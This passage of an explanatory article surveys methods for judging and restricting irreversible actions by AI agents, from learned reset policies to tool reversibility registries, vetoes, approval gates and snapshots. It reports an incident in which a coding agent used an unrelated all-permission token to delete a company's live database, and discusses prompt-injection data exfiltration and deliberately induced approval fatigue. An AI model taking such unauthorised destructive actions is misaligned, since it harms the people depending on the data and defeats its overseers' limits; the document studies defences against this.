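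The deadline for undoing an action matters because people need time to notice a mistake. The cloud hosting company Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its documentation page *Backups*. Suppose there is a 30% chance each day that someone notices a wrongly deleted file. People would then notice 51% of such mistakes within two days and 88% within six. Even a daily backup can miss up to a day of work.

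### Learning the way back

A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to do this. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning to the kind of state in which the task began, such as standing upright.

The reset policy learns a value *Q*<sub>reset</sub>(*s*, *a*), the reset reward it expects after action *a* in state *s*. If a successful reset is worth 1 and a failed one 0, this is the estimated probability of getting back. The agent uses it as follows:

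1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. If *Q*<sub>reset</sub>(*s*, *a*) is below a threshold *Q*<sub>min</sub>, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. Otherwise the agent acts, and the forward policy learns from the result.
3. When the attempt ends, the reset policy tries to return to the start and learns from that as well.
4. If it fails *N* times in a row, a person steps in, which is called a hard reset.

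Value estimates can be badly wrong for states the agent has never visited, so the agent keeps several estimates (20 in most of the experiments) and by default stops if any of them is below the threshold.

In a small grid, raising *Q*<sub>min</sub> from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. Another grid had two equally good goals, and the reset policy kept the agent away from the one it could never leave. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half the hard resets. A simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and ended up with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time at the bottom.

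The main weakness is that the agent can't learn to avoid an irreversible state until it has been in that state or a similar one. A storage agent, for example, would have to delete a backup volume or something similar before its estimate was of much use. Eysenbach and colleagues also treat all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. In their simulations, the agent had exact information about whether it was back at the start, which a real robot has to work out from noisy sensors.

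The estimate also depends on what the designer counts as a reset. In the puck task, the reset reward measures how far the puck is from its starting point, so an arm that scratched the table while returning the puck would still get full credit. A low value may mean that no policy could get back to the start, or only that the reset policy hasn't yet learned how.

### Learning which state comes first

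*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) estimates reversibility without training an agent to go back. The method uses the fact that events on either side of an irreversible step always happen in the same order. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains this with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls from a table shatters, so any recording shows it on the table before it shows it on the floor. A ball bounces back up, so a random pair of moments shows it on the floor first about half the time.

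To train the classifier, the researchers take two moments from the same stretch of recorded experience, shuffle them, and have a neural network predict which came first. The recording's timestamps supply the right answers, so nobody has to label the data. If the network assigns a high enough probability to state *A* coming before state *B*, the agent treats a step from *A* to *B* as irreversible. It can either subtract a fixed penalty from the reward or reject the action and pick again until it finds one that seems reversible.

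Refusal worked very well on Cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole. With a well-chosen threshold, even an agent that proposed random actions kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically scored below 3,000. In a grid where walking on the grass ruins it, an agent with the penalty kept to the path, although nobody had told it that grass mattered.

The penalty also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can jam them in corners. About half the levels require at least one irreversible push, so an agent that refused every such push would fail them. The agent with the penalty solved nearly all the levels.

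However, the classifier learns how often people or agents reversed a change, which doesn't always show whether they could have. Suppose engineers archive files in 100 recorded jobs and later move them back in 20. The recordings contain 100 changes from live to archived and 20 in the other direction, so "live" comes first in 83% of them. With a threshold of 80%, the classifier would call archiving irreversible, although the engineers could have reversed it at any time. Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is more dangerous. If an engineer deletes a volume and creates an empty one with the same name, a classifier that sees only the list of volumes will learn that deletion is easy to reverse.

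Actions that take many steps to reverse are another problem, because the classifier compares only moments within a fixed time window. Ferret shows a Sokoban push that takes 17 actions to reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the fixed window and the single threshold for every kind of action. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how likely the agent is to return within *K* steps. This makes the time limit easier to adjust, but the estimate still comes from experience.

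Irreversible actions are rare, at about 1% in Sokoban, so a classifier that labeled every action reversible would be right about 99% of the time while missing every irreversible action.

### Declaring a class for each tool

Software tools have documentation, so someone can decide how reversible a tool is before any agent uses it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility and apply them to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to tools. Their system looks up a tool's declared class, whereas POLAR searches for an undo sequence when a call arrives.

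| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
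| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can restore or make up for the effect | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical objects. Exact restoration, which R1 promises, has three requirements:

- A version history or a saved copy must contain the whole earlier state.
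- Whoever is acting must already be able to write that state back without anyone's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A detailed log of what an agent deleted might meet the first requirement and neither of the others.

A tool's class describes what happens if the call works as requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctions. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. An unknown tool counts as R4. Rules can lower the class for particular inputs, but they have to be narrow. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. A company can also lower a tool to R1 by saving the earlier state before each call. If the save fails, the original class applies.

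More than half of the 203 tools that take any action are in R4. Each tool appears in the registry once, however often agents use it, so this is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible.

### Checking the labels

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of its labels and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His rating matched the draft for 75 of the other 148, or 50.7%.

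| Draft class | Tools rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | – |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | – | 4 |

The 50.7% figure measures agreement, not accuracy, because neither set of labels is known to be correct. The reviewer is a coauthor, and for 139 of the tools he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. At least one proposed rating was wrong because the AI system overlooked that a browser search tool can write its results to a file. Many differences between the two sets came from assumptions that the class definitions don't settle, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change.

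The sample includes every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, so the figure also doesn't represent agreement across the whole registry. Weighting each class by its size in the registry gives agreement of about 74%.

The R1 row is the most worrying. The suggested policy lets an agent use tools labeled exactly restorable without asking, but only one of the 31 tools that the draft gave that label kept it.

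MCP has its own labels, which developers can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and the result matched the registry's class for 363. The developers' labels can't express compensation, so none of them translates to R2. Ten tools that the registry calls irreversible had labels that translate to R0. Across all classes, relying on the developers' labels would mean skipping approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry and requiring it for 41 that don't.

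The software that applies the classes also passed all 738 of its rule checks. Since the expected answers came from the same rules, this confirms only that the software follows the rules.

### When the user changes the request

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by reversibility for a different purpose, which is to let users revise a request while an agent is working on it. The agent can adapt only as far as it can undo what it has already done.

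| Class | Definition | Example | Nearest class in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Doesn't change the world | Reading a file | R0 |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | R1 |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but another action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | R2 |
| Irreversible | Compensation is impossible or too expensive | Deleting unique data without a backup | R4 |

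If a revised request conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, the agent can't avoid the work or expense of compensating for it. If the request conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy it. Both limits follow from the definitions, so a better model doesn't help at that point, though a tool with an undo function would have.

Zhai and colleagues also give a rule for how much completed work an agent should keep when a request is revised. The agent goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

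The four classes have no equivalent of R3, so an action that only a hosting company's staff could reverse would have to count as either compensable or irreversible. The formal definition of the first class is also too weak. It requires that doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a volume. Only the added condition that the world doesn't change excludes deletion.

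Zhai and colleagues measure a task's reversibility by the share of its tools in the first two classes. In the storage example, A, B and C have exact inverses, so the share is 3/5. They infer that at least 2/5 of the actions in an average run will have unavoidable costs. This inference holds only if an agent uses tools like D and E at least as often as their share of the list, and the engineer uses them in only 5% of jobs.

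### The same command on another server

Whether an action can be undone depends on where it runs. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) relates the founder's account of an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent, the editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file it found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing domain names but that permitted everything. The agent then sent one command to Railway, the hosting company, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

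Deleting the same volume on Railway's dashboard would have started a 48-hour wait during which PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion. The deletion ran immediately because it was made through the programming interface. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

The founder said the backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them on the volume they were meant to protect. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes his post, which cites a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume "deletes all backups". His most recent other copy was three months old. If PocketOS had kept a current copy elsewhere, the same command would have set it back by some hours of work.

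The founder announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, which Railway had at first indicated it couldn't do. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware reported that the restoration was apparently complete. No outsider seems to have checked this. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab also says the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable, which conflicts with the founder's claim that they were gone.

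Neither the agent nor PocketOS could reverse the deletion, but Railway's staff could. That makes it R3 by the definitions above, although it looked like R4 over the weekend. Recovering the data didn't undo the disruption that weekend, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

Railway has since added the 48-hour wait to its programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups too, so the same command can now be undone for two days. The wait applies only to whole volumes, though, and an agent can do as much damage inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a group of tables asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The customer was told that the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards cover deletions of its infrastructure.

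### Restoring old data can destroy newer work

During that weekend, PocketOS's customers rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A database restored to its Friday state contains none of that work. Railway also warns that restoring a backup removes any newer backups, although the company keeps the volume being replaced.

Waghmare and Sufi studied this problem using text files. An agent saved a copy of a file and then edited the file, and sometimes someone else edited it later. The researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit with one of three methods. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the two sets of changes.

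| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

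The results were the same for all four file formats. When the test made saving a copy impossible, the system raised the edit to R4 and didn't carry it out.

Similar tests covered six tools for Git, which records versions of files, and SQLite, a small database. The tests used 16 scenarios with two sample texts each, and a complete repeat gave identical results. Some undo commands failed in ways that would be easy to miss.

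| What happened | Undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an ordinary Git commit (a saved version) | Soft reset | Fully restored |
| The agent commits in the middle of a merge | Soft reset | Files return, but Git loses its record of the merge |
| The agent commits, then a colleague commits | Go back one commit | Removes the colleague's commit from the branch and keeps the agent's |
| The agent creates a table | Delete the table | Fully restored |
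| The agent creates a table with automatic numbering | Delete the table | An empty internal table remains |
| The agent creates a table, then a colleague adds a row | Delete the table | Matches the starting state, but the colleague's row is gone |
| The agent changes a value | Roll back | Nothing happens, because the change is already final |
| The agent changes a value after saving the old one | Write the old value back if nobody has changed it since | Restored, or left alone if a colleague has changed the row |

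The colleague's lost row is the most instructive case because comparing the database before the action and after the undo would show a perfect restoration. Eysenbach and colleagues' reset policy could make the same mistake, since it is rewarded for returning to the starting state. The merge result is also evidence against the registry's R1 label for Git commits. Waghmare and Sufi chose cases likely to reveal problems, and nobody in them edited anything during an undo, so the tests can't establish how often recovery fails in practice.

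Even closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the browser and the page. In the tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers, while a page that saved every keystroke locally kept everything.

### What other people have seen

Disclosure is harder to reverse than deletion because restoring a backup doesn't change what other people know. If an agent publishes a private file, anyone who read it still knows the contents after the file's settings are restored. The registry therefore puts any tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. Notifications that merely accompany another change don't count, which is one reason the review produced so many higher ratings.

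Zhai and colleagues instead list a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. The right class depends on the email. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time. If the email contains a password, the company can change the password, but it has no comparable remedy if the email contains a patient's diagnosis.

Disclosure also takes two steps, reading something private and then contacting the outside world, and each can look harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a session guard for this. After an agent reads any data, the guard raises the rating to R4 for every later call that could send data out, unless all the destinations are on an approved list.

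The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks and checked where different rules would have made the agent stop and ask a person. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and in 29 of those 47 they could identify the action responsible.

| Rule | Attack actions it would have stopped at, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
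|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change (read/write rule) | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard catches 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with nine more approval requests. It catches all 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way of sending data out. That decision is reasonable, since an agent can put private data in the address it requests. But all 11 come from simulated workplace chats, where the guard would have asked for approval 47 times in harmless runs instead of 34. The tradeoff is excellent if it holds up, but 11 cases from one setting are weak evidence that the guard works better in general.

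The replay also doesn't show whether a person would have refused the requests. This matters because each rule produces about 1.6 requests per harmless run. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished under the guard without any requests.

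## Restricting actions according to how reversible they are

Once an action has a reversibility score, the designer has to decide how the system should use it. The system can penalize actions with low scores or refuse every action that scores below a threshold. It can also hold an action until a person approves it, delay it so that someone has time to cancel it, or first save a copy of whatever the action will change.

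### A price on irreversibility

A penalty is the most flexible of these, because it lets an agent do something irreversible when the gain is large enough. For the storage bill, the agent could maximize

score = saving − *w* × (1 − reversibility),

where *w* is the charge in dollars for an action that nobody can reverse at all. It does the same job as λ in an impact penalty.

| *w* | A. Compress logs | B. Archive cold files | C. Delete duplicates after a snapshot | D. Delete old volumes without a snapshot | E. Delete the backup volume | Chosen | Net value |
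|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | 250 | 325 | 100 | 400 | E | −$9,100 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 200 | 250 | −400 | −100 | C | $400 |
| $3,000 | 100 | 0 | −50 | −2,400 | −2,100 | A | $100 |

E saves $500 more than C but is 0.85 less reversible, so the agent picks E whenever *w* is below 500/0.85, or about $588. Between $588 and $2,000 it picks C, and above $2,000 it picks A. It never picks D, because E is equally irreversible and saves more.

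The lower end of the range that leads to C depends on how much E appears to save. With *w* at $1,000, C scores 250, so the agent switches to E if it estimates that E will save more than $1,250, even if that estimate is wrong. An agent that misreads a price list and expects to save $90,000 by deleting the backups will delete them at any *w* below $89,900. Hard search tends to find such overestimates, and a large enough one will make the agent choose E at any fixed weight.

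If the whole bill is $5,000, the company can cap every estimated saving at that amount, and a *w* above $4,900 will then always protect the backups. But the agent does nothing except compress logs at any *w* above $2,000, so protecting the backups this way also prevents its other actions.

If the system vetoes every action with a reversibility score below 0.80, only A, B and C remain, and the agent picks C however much it expects to save with E. These scores can also be rough, since C passes with any score from 0.80 to 1. However, both methods fail if a reversibility score is wrong enough. If someone gives E a reversibility of 0.95, perhaps because they assume the hosting company keeps its own copies, E passes the veto and scores 850 with *w* at $1,000.

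### What the action could destroy

Deleting a scratch file is as irreversible as deleting the backup volume. Suppose nobody needs the scratch file and deleting it saves $5. With *w* at $1,000, the deletion scores −995, so the agent leaves the file alone. The agent would delete it only if *w* were below $5, and at that weight it would prefer to delete the backups. A veto based only on reversibility also treats the two deletions the same way.

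The weight therefore has to reflect the stakes. The company could set *w* at $1 for scratch files, $1,000 for files that its staff could recreate and $100,000 for customers' records. Deleting the scratch file then scores 4, and deleting the backup volume scores −99,100. A veto can also reflect the stakes if it applies only to data that the company can't replace.

Perfect weights would equal the hidden costs, which the designer doesn't know. But sorting data into three classes is much easier than estimating the expected loss from each action, and the weights can be very inaccurate and still work. If C scores 250, any weight above $650 on customers' records keeps the agent from choosing E.

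### Refusing, asking, waiting and copying

A veto works without anyone's attention, so it suits actions the company would never want. Its drawback is that it also blocks an irreversible action when that action is the only good option, as D would be if the agent had no alternative.

Human approval suits actions whose value depends on something the agent doesn't know. An engineer can ask colleagues whether anyone still uses an old volume, then approve or refuse D each time based on their answers.

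A delayed action goes ahead unless someone objects, whereas an action that needs approval waits until someone agrees. A delay therefore demands less attention, but it protects only against mistakes that people notice in time. If E's $900 is a monthly saving, waiting 48 hours costs only $60, which is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss of $10,000 by more than 0.6%. A delay makes no sense for urgent actions, such as cancelling a stolen password.

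Saving a copy first makes the action more reversible. If a snapshot of the old volumes costs $50 for a month, D saves $550 instead of $600, and its reversibility might rise from 0 to about 0.85. With *w* at $1,000, D would then score 400 and beat C. But a copy doesn't undo the harm when outsiders have seen private information.

These methods also work better together. A maximizer proposes E in every job, so with approval alone, the company's engineers have to refuse E every time. If the company also adds a $1,000 penalty, the agent proposes C and nobody has to review anything. The approval rule then matters only when an apparent saving is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

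### Searching for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a veto for AI agents that handle customer requests. The veto blocks a tool call unless it can find a sequence of further calls that would undo the call's effects. A person first writes down what could reverse the effects of each tool that changes something. Each entry belongs to one of five tiers.

| Tier | What the entry records | Score of the step |
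|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes this one | *c* |
| T2 | The effect can be undone while some condition holds | *c* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool makes up for part of the effect | *c* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The tool uses up something for good | 0 |
| T5 | The effect reaches someone outside the system, as an email does | 0 |

Here *c* is the person's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1, and the loss stands for things like a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, a T3 step scores 0.81.

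When the agent proposes a call, the software works out the current state from the database and the calls already made, so the agent's false beliefs don't affect the check. It then works backward from the most recent proposed call, looking for steps that would undo each call and checking their conditions against the current state. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The software refuses the call if it can't complete a sequence or the score is below 0.80.

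Scoring a sequence by its weakest step prevents harmless steps from hiding a disastrous one. If nine steps score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is 0.9, which would pass, but the minimum is 0. However, the minimum doesn't reflect how small losses add up, so ten steps that each score 0.81 pass as easily as one. The software adds up the losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

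The sequence is an untested plan, because the software doesn't run it or simulate the state that the proposed call would produce. If the person who wrote the entries forgot that a tool also sends an email, the software may approve an irreversible call.

Kang and colleagues tested the veto on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran six models on 50 tasks from each domain, three times per task. The table gives the average task reward without and with the veto.

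| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

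The reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two strongest. In retail, five of the six models did worse, probably because the software treated returns and exchanges as irreversible effects on the outside world and refused them, although customers are often entitled to request them. It blocked returns 150 times for gpt-oss-120B alone.

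Some of these averages are unreliable because technical errors ended many runs, including more than half of Gemini's retail runs. Kang and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to pairs of runs in which both versions finished. In this comparison, four gains and four losses have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. Three of the gains are on airline tasks, and three of the losses are on retail tasks.

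Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the veto prevented, and nobody labelled the 1,745 calls it blocked as harmful or harmless. Another test makes it doubtful that the search for an undo sequence caused the airline gains. The airline's tools have no T1 entries, so when the researchers allowed only T1, the software refused nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Perhaps a weak agent makes so many wrong changes that blocking most changes helps, regardless of which ones are blocked.

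A company with a capable agent should probably not expect a higher reward from a veto like this. The company would have to justify the veto by the losses it prevents, which this experiment didn't measure. The undo sequence may still be useful for approvals, because it shows a reviewer how the company would reverse the action and what that would require.

### Reversing a series of actions

Databases prevent half-finished work by grouping operations into transactions, which either complete or have no effect. A flight booking and a hotel booking can't share a transaction, because neither company will keep a transaction open while it waits for the other. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga. Each step in a saga completes separately and has a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed ones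 in reverse order.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to teams of language model agents. In its main example, the agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, another hotel and the flight home. If no train is available, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the outward flight, paying any fees, and plans again. It records each booking, the reasons for it and the bookings that depend on it, so it doesn't have to rely on an agent's memory.

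Chang and Geng's tests show the need for such a record more clearly than they show the value of the cancellations. In one planning problem, a driver reached the airport at 12:40, and news of a traffic jam arrived at 1:00. The language model DeepSeek R1 then made a new schedule in which he left for the airport after 1:00. Chang and Geng tried four planning scenarios and gave no success rates. They claim that only SagaLLM handled the traffic jam correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. None of the scenarios involved cancelling a real booking.

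Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence in *STRATUS* that undoing actions helps. Their system of AI agents repairs cloud failures without human help. Before each repair, it records the current state. An agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system calculates the severity of the failure, a weighted sum of the numbers of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. It keeps the repair if the severity has not increased. Otherwise a separate agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

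Suppose the severity starts at 15 and a faulty update raises it to 30. The system undoes the update, and the severity returns to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that once a repair is completed or reversed, the severity never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undoing restores the recorded state exactly. To make the second assumption more plausible, the system refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

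They tested this with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try again | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Try again without undoing | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Best competing agent | 6 (46.2%) | 223 seconds |

Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between the first two rows is large. Without undo, each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. A restriction can therefore make an agent more useful, although the vetoes on retail tasks did not. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, but in eight of them it relied on restarting components, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix lasting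 faults.

The guarantee also covers only what the severity score includes. Deleting the storage company's backup volume would trigger no alert, break no service and disable no machine, so the severity would stay the same and the system would keep the change. The company's only protection would be the other rule, which blocks commands the system can't undo. Customers may also experience an outage during a failed repair, and restoring the machines can't undo that outage.

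*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, concludes that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

### A snapshot before each deletion

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) proposes keeping backups so that actions can be undone when every earlier check has failed. The language model runs in a process that can only propose actions, and a second process checks each proposal and carries it out. The model can't access the second process's rules or backups, because an agent that could delete the backups could make its actions impossible to undo.

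The checks run from the most predictable to the least. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, then pattern matching and a small classifier look for signs of an attack, then a separate language model judges what remains, and finally a person decides. Before the system overwrites or deletes a file or changes its configuration, it saves the old contents, which a user can restore with one command.

By default, the system keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. If it discards the oldest first, an agent that makes 101 changes in an afternoon will push out the first snapshot the same day, so people may have much less than 30 days to notice a mistake. The system also can't reverse sent emails or calls to other companies' services. A local snapshot would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was on its hosting provider's servers. Fokou recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible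 actions that affect outsiders.

Fokou tested the checks by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model and feeding harmful actions directly to the second process. The default settings blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked every attack, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. These results are probably optimistic, because he had closed gaps in the rules that earlier tests exposed. He reports no test of whether the snapshots restore what an agent has destroyed.

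### Instructions to a model and rules in software

A developer can also tell a model which actions to avoid. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, says that Claude models should be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate ways for people to oversee AI. It also says they should avoid inappropriate, dangerous or harmful actions. But the model has to judge for itself whether deleting a particular storage volume is harmful, and the document can't stop the command if the model judges wrongly.

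A rule enforced in software applies whatever the model concludes. In STRATUS, the agents that diagnose failures can't run commands that change the system, because their tools reject such commands. Compiled code in Fokou's program blocks changes to the program's own core files, and no setting turns this off. Railway's software also enforces a 48-hour wait before deleting a volume. The people who build an agent's tools or run the service behind them are in the best position to write these rules, because a model's developer can't add a waiting period to another company's database.

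Instructions and training are still useful. When Fokou sent his attacks through the models instead of bypassing them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every one, even without safety instructions in the prompt. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, agreed to delete files. A trained model can also recognize a dangerous action that nobody thought to write a rule against.

But these tests used deliberate attacks, and refusing an attack is different from noticing one's own mistake. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also running Claude. A company should therefore use a rule in software to restrict actions that could destroy something irreplaceable, and rely on the model's good judgement only to reduce how often that rule is needed.

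### How many requests a person can judge

People who receive many harmless approval requests may start approving them without reading them. Fokou points out that an attacker could cause this approval fatigue deliberately by flooding a reviewer with requests. His system limits how often it sends requests and blocks any action that nobody approves within 300 seconds. An action therefore can't go ahead just because the reviewer is away, but harmless work also stops when no reviewer is available.

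A gate that requires approval for more actions can prevent less harm. Suppose 60% of harmful actions are irreversible and high-stakes. If one gate requires approval only for irreversible, high-stakes actions, and a reviewer with few requests refuses 90% of the harmful ones, the gate stops 54% of all harmful actions. A second gate requires approval for every change, so it covers all harmful actions, but its tired reviewer refuses only 30% of them. The second gate would be better only if its reviewer refused more than 54%. At the 1.6 requests per harmless run that Waghmare and Sufi counted, a company with 50 such runs a day would have to review 80 requests a day.

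The percentages in this example are invented, and none of the experiments above provides measured ones. Waghmare and Sufi's replay involved no reviewers. Fokou wrote 12 cases meant to need a person's decision, but only four reached that stage, and his test program supplied the answers. Approval fatigue is plausible, and designers should plan for it, but these studies don't establish how quickly it sets in or how much it matters.

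They do offer some evidence on how to keep the number of requests down. In Fokou's tests, automatic checks settled nearly all of the 280 attacks, and only one needed a person. But he expects people to switch off a system that keeps blocking legitimate work, as they did with overzealous antivirus software.

Asking less often is risky if the system infers consent too easily. As an alternative to its veto, POLAR can ask the customer to confirm an action it can't undo. But it first searches the customer's last three messages for words such as "yes", "okay" and "please", and if it finds one without a negation, it takes the action without asking. It may therefore treat "Could you please check my booking?" as approval for a cancellation. Kang and colleagues say they haven't validated this check, and they withheld its reward results because their archived records conflicted with the figures they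 had submitted.

A system could also learn which actions a user always approves and stop asking about them. Fokou considers this promising but warns that an attacker could submit many harmless requests until the system no longer asks about a harmful one. The storage company could avoid this by approving a narrow class of actions in advance, such as deleting duplicates during the next month as long as a snapshot exists. The engineer would then make a single decision with full attention, and the agent couldn't gain broader permission through a record of good behavior.

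## Whether these restrictions bound permanent losses

A bound on permanent losses is a ceiling on the probability of losing options for good, or on the expected loss, over a stated period. For example, the storage company might require that its agent have at most a 1% chance of taking an irreversible action without approval over the next 100 jobs. Knowing that the gate catches 95% of irreversible actions is not enough to set a bound, because the risk also depends on how often the agent attempts them and for how long.

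A ceiling on expected cost permits different actions than a ceiling on probability. A certain loss of $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million have the same expected cost, but a small company might survive only the first.

### Why permanent losses deserve extra weight

In the 1970s, economists studying land use found that ordinary cost-benefit calculations favour irreversible decisions too often. The two standard papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

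Suppose acting now is worth 10 but destroys an option that is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0. A decision maker who can wait until the value is known will keep the option if it is worth 16, and otherwise act and gain 10, so waiting is worth (16 + 10)/2 = 13 on average. Comparing 10 with the option's average value of 8 would wrongly favour acting now.

The option value is the difference between 13 and the 10 that she would get by deciding now. If *A* is the value of acting and *V* the value of the option, it is

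E[max(*A*, *V*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*V*]).

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always make the choice she would have made anyway. The result doesn't depend on disliking risk, so a person who cares only about average outcomes should still wait.

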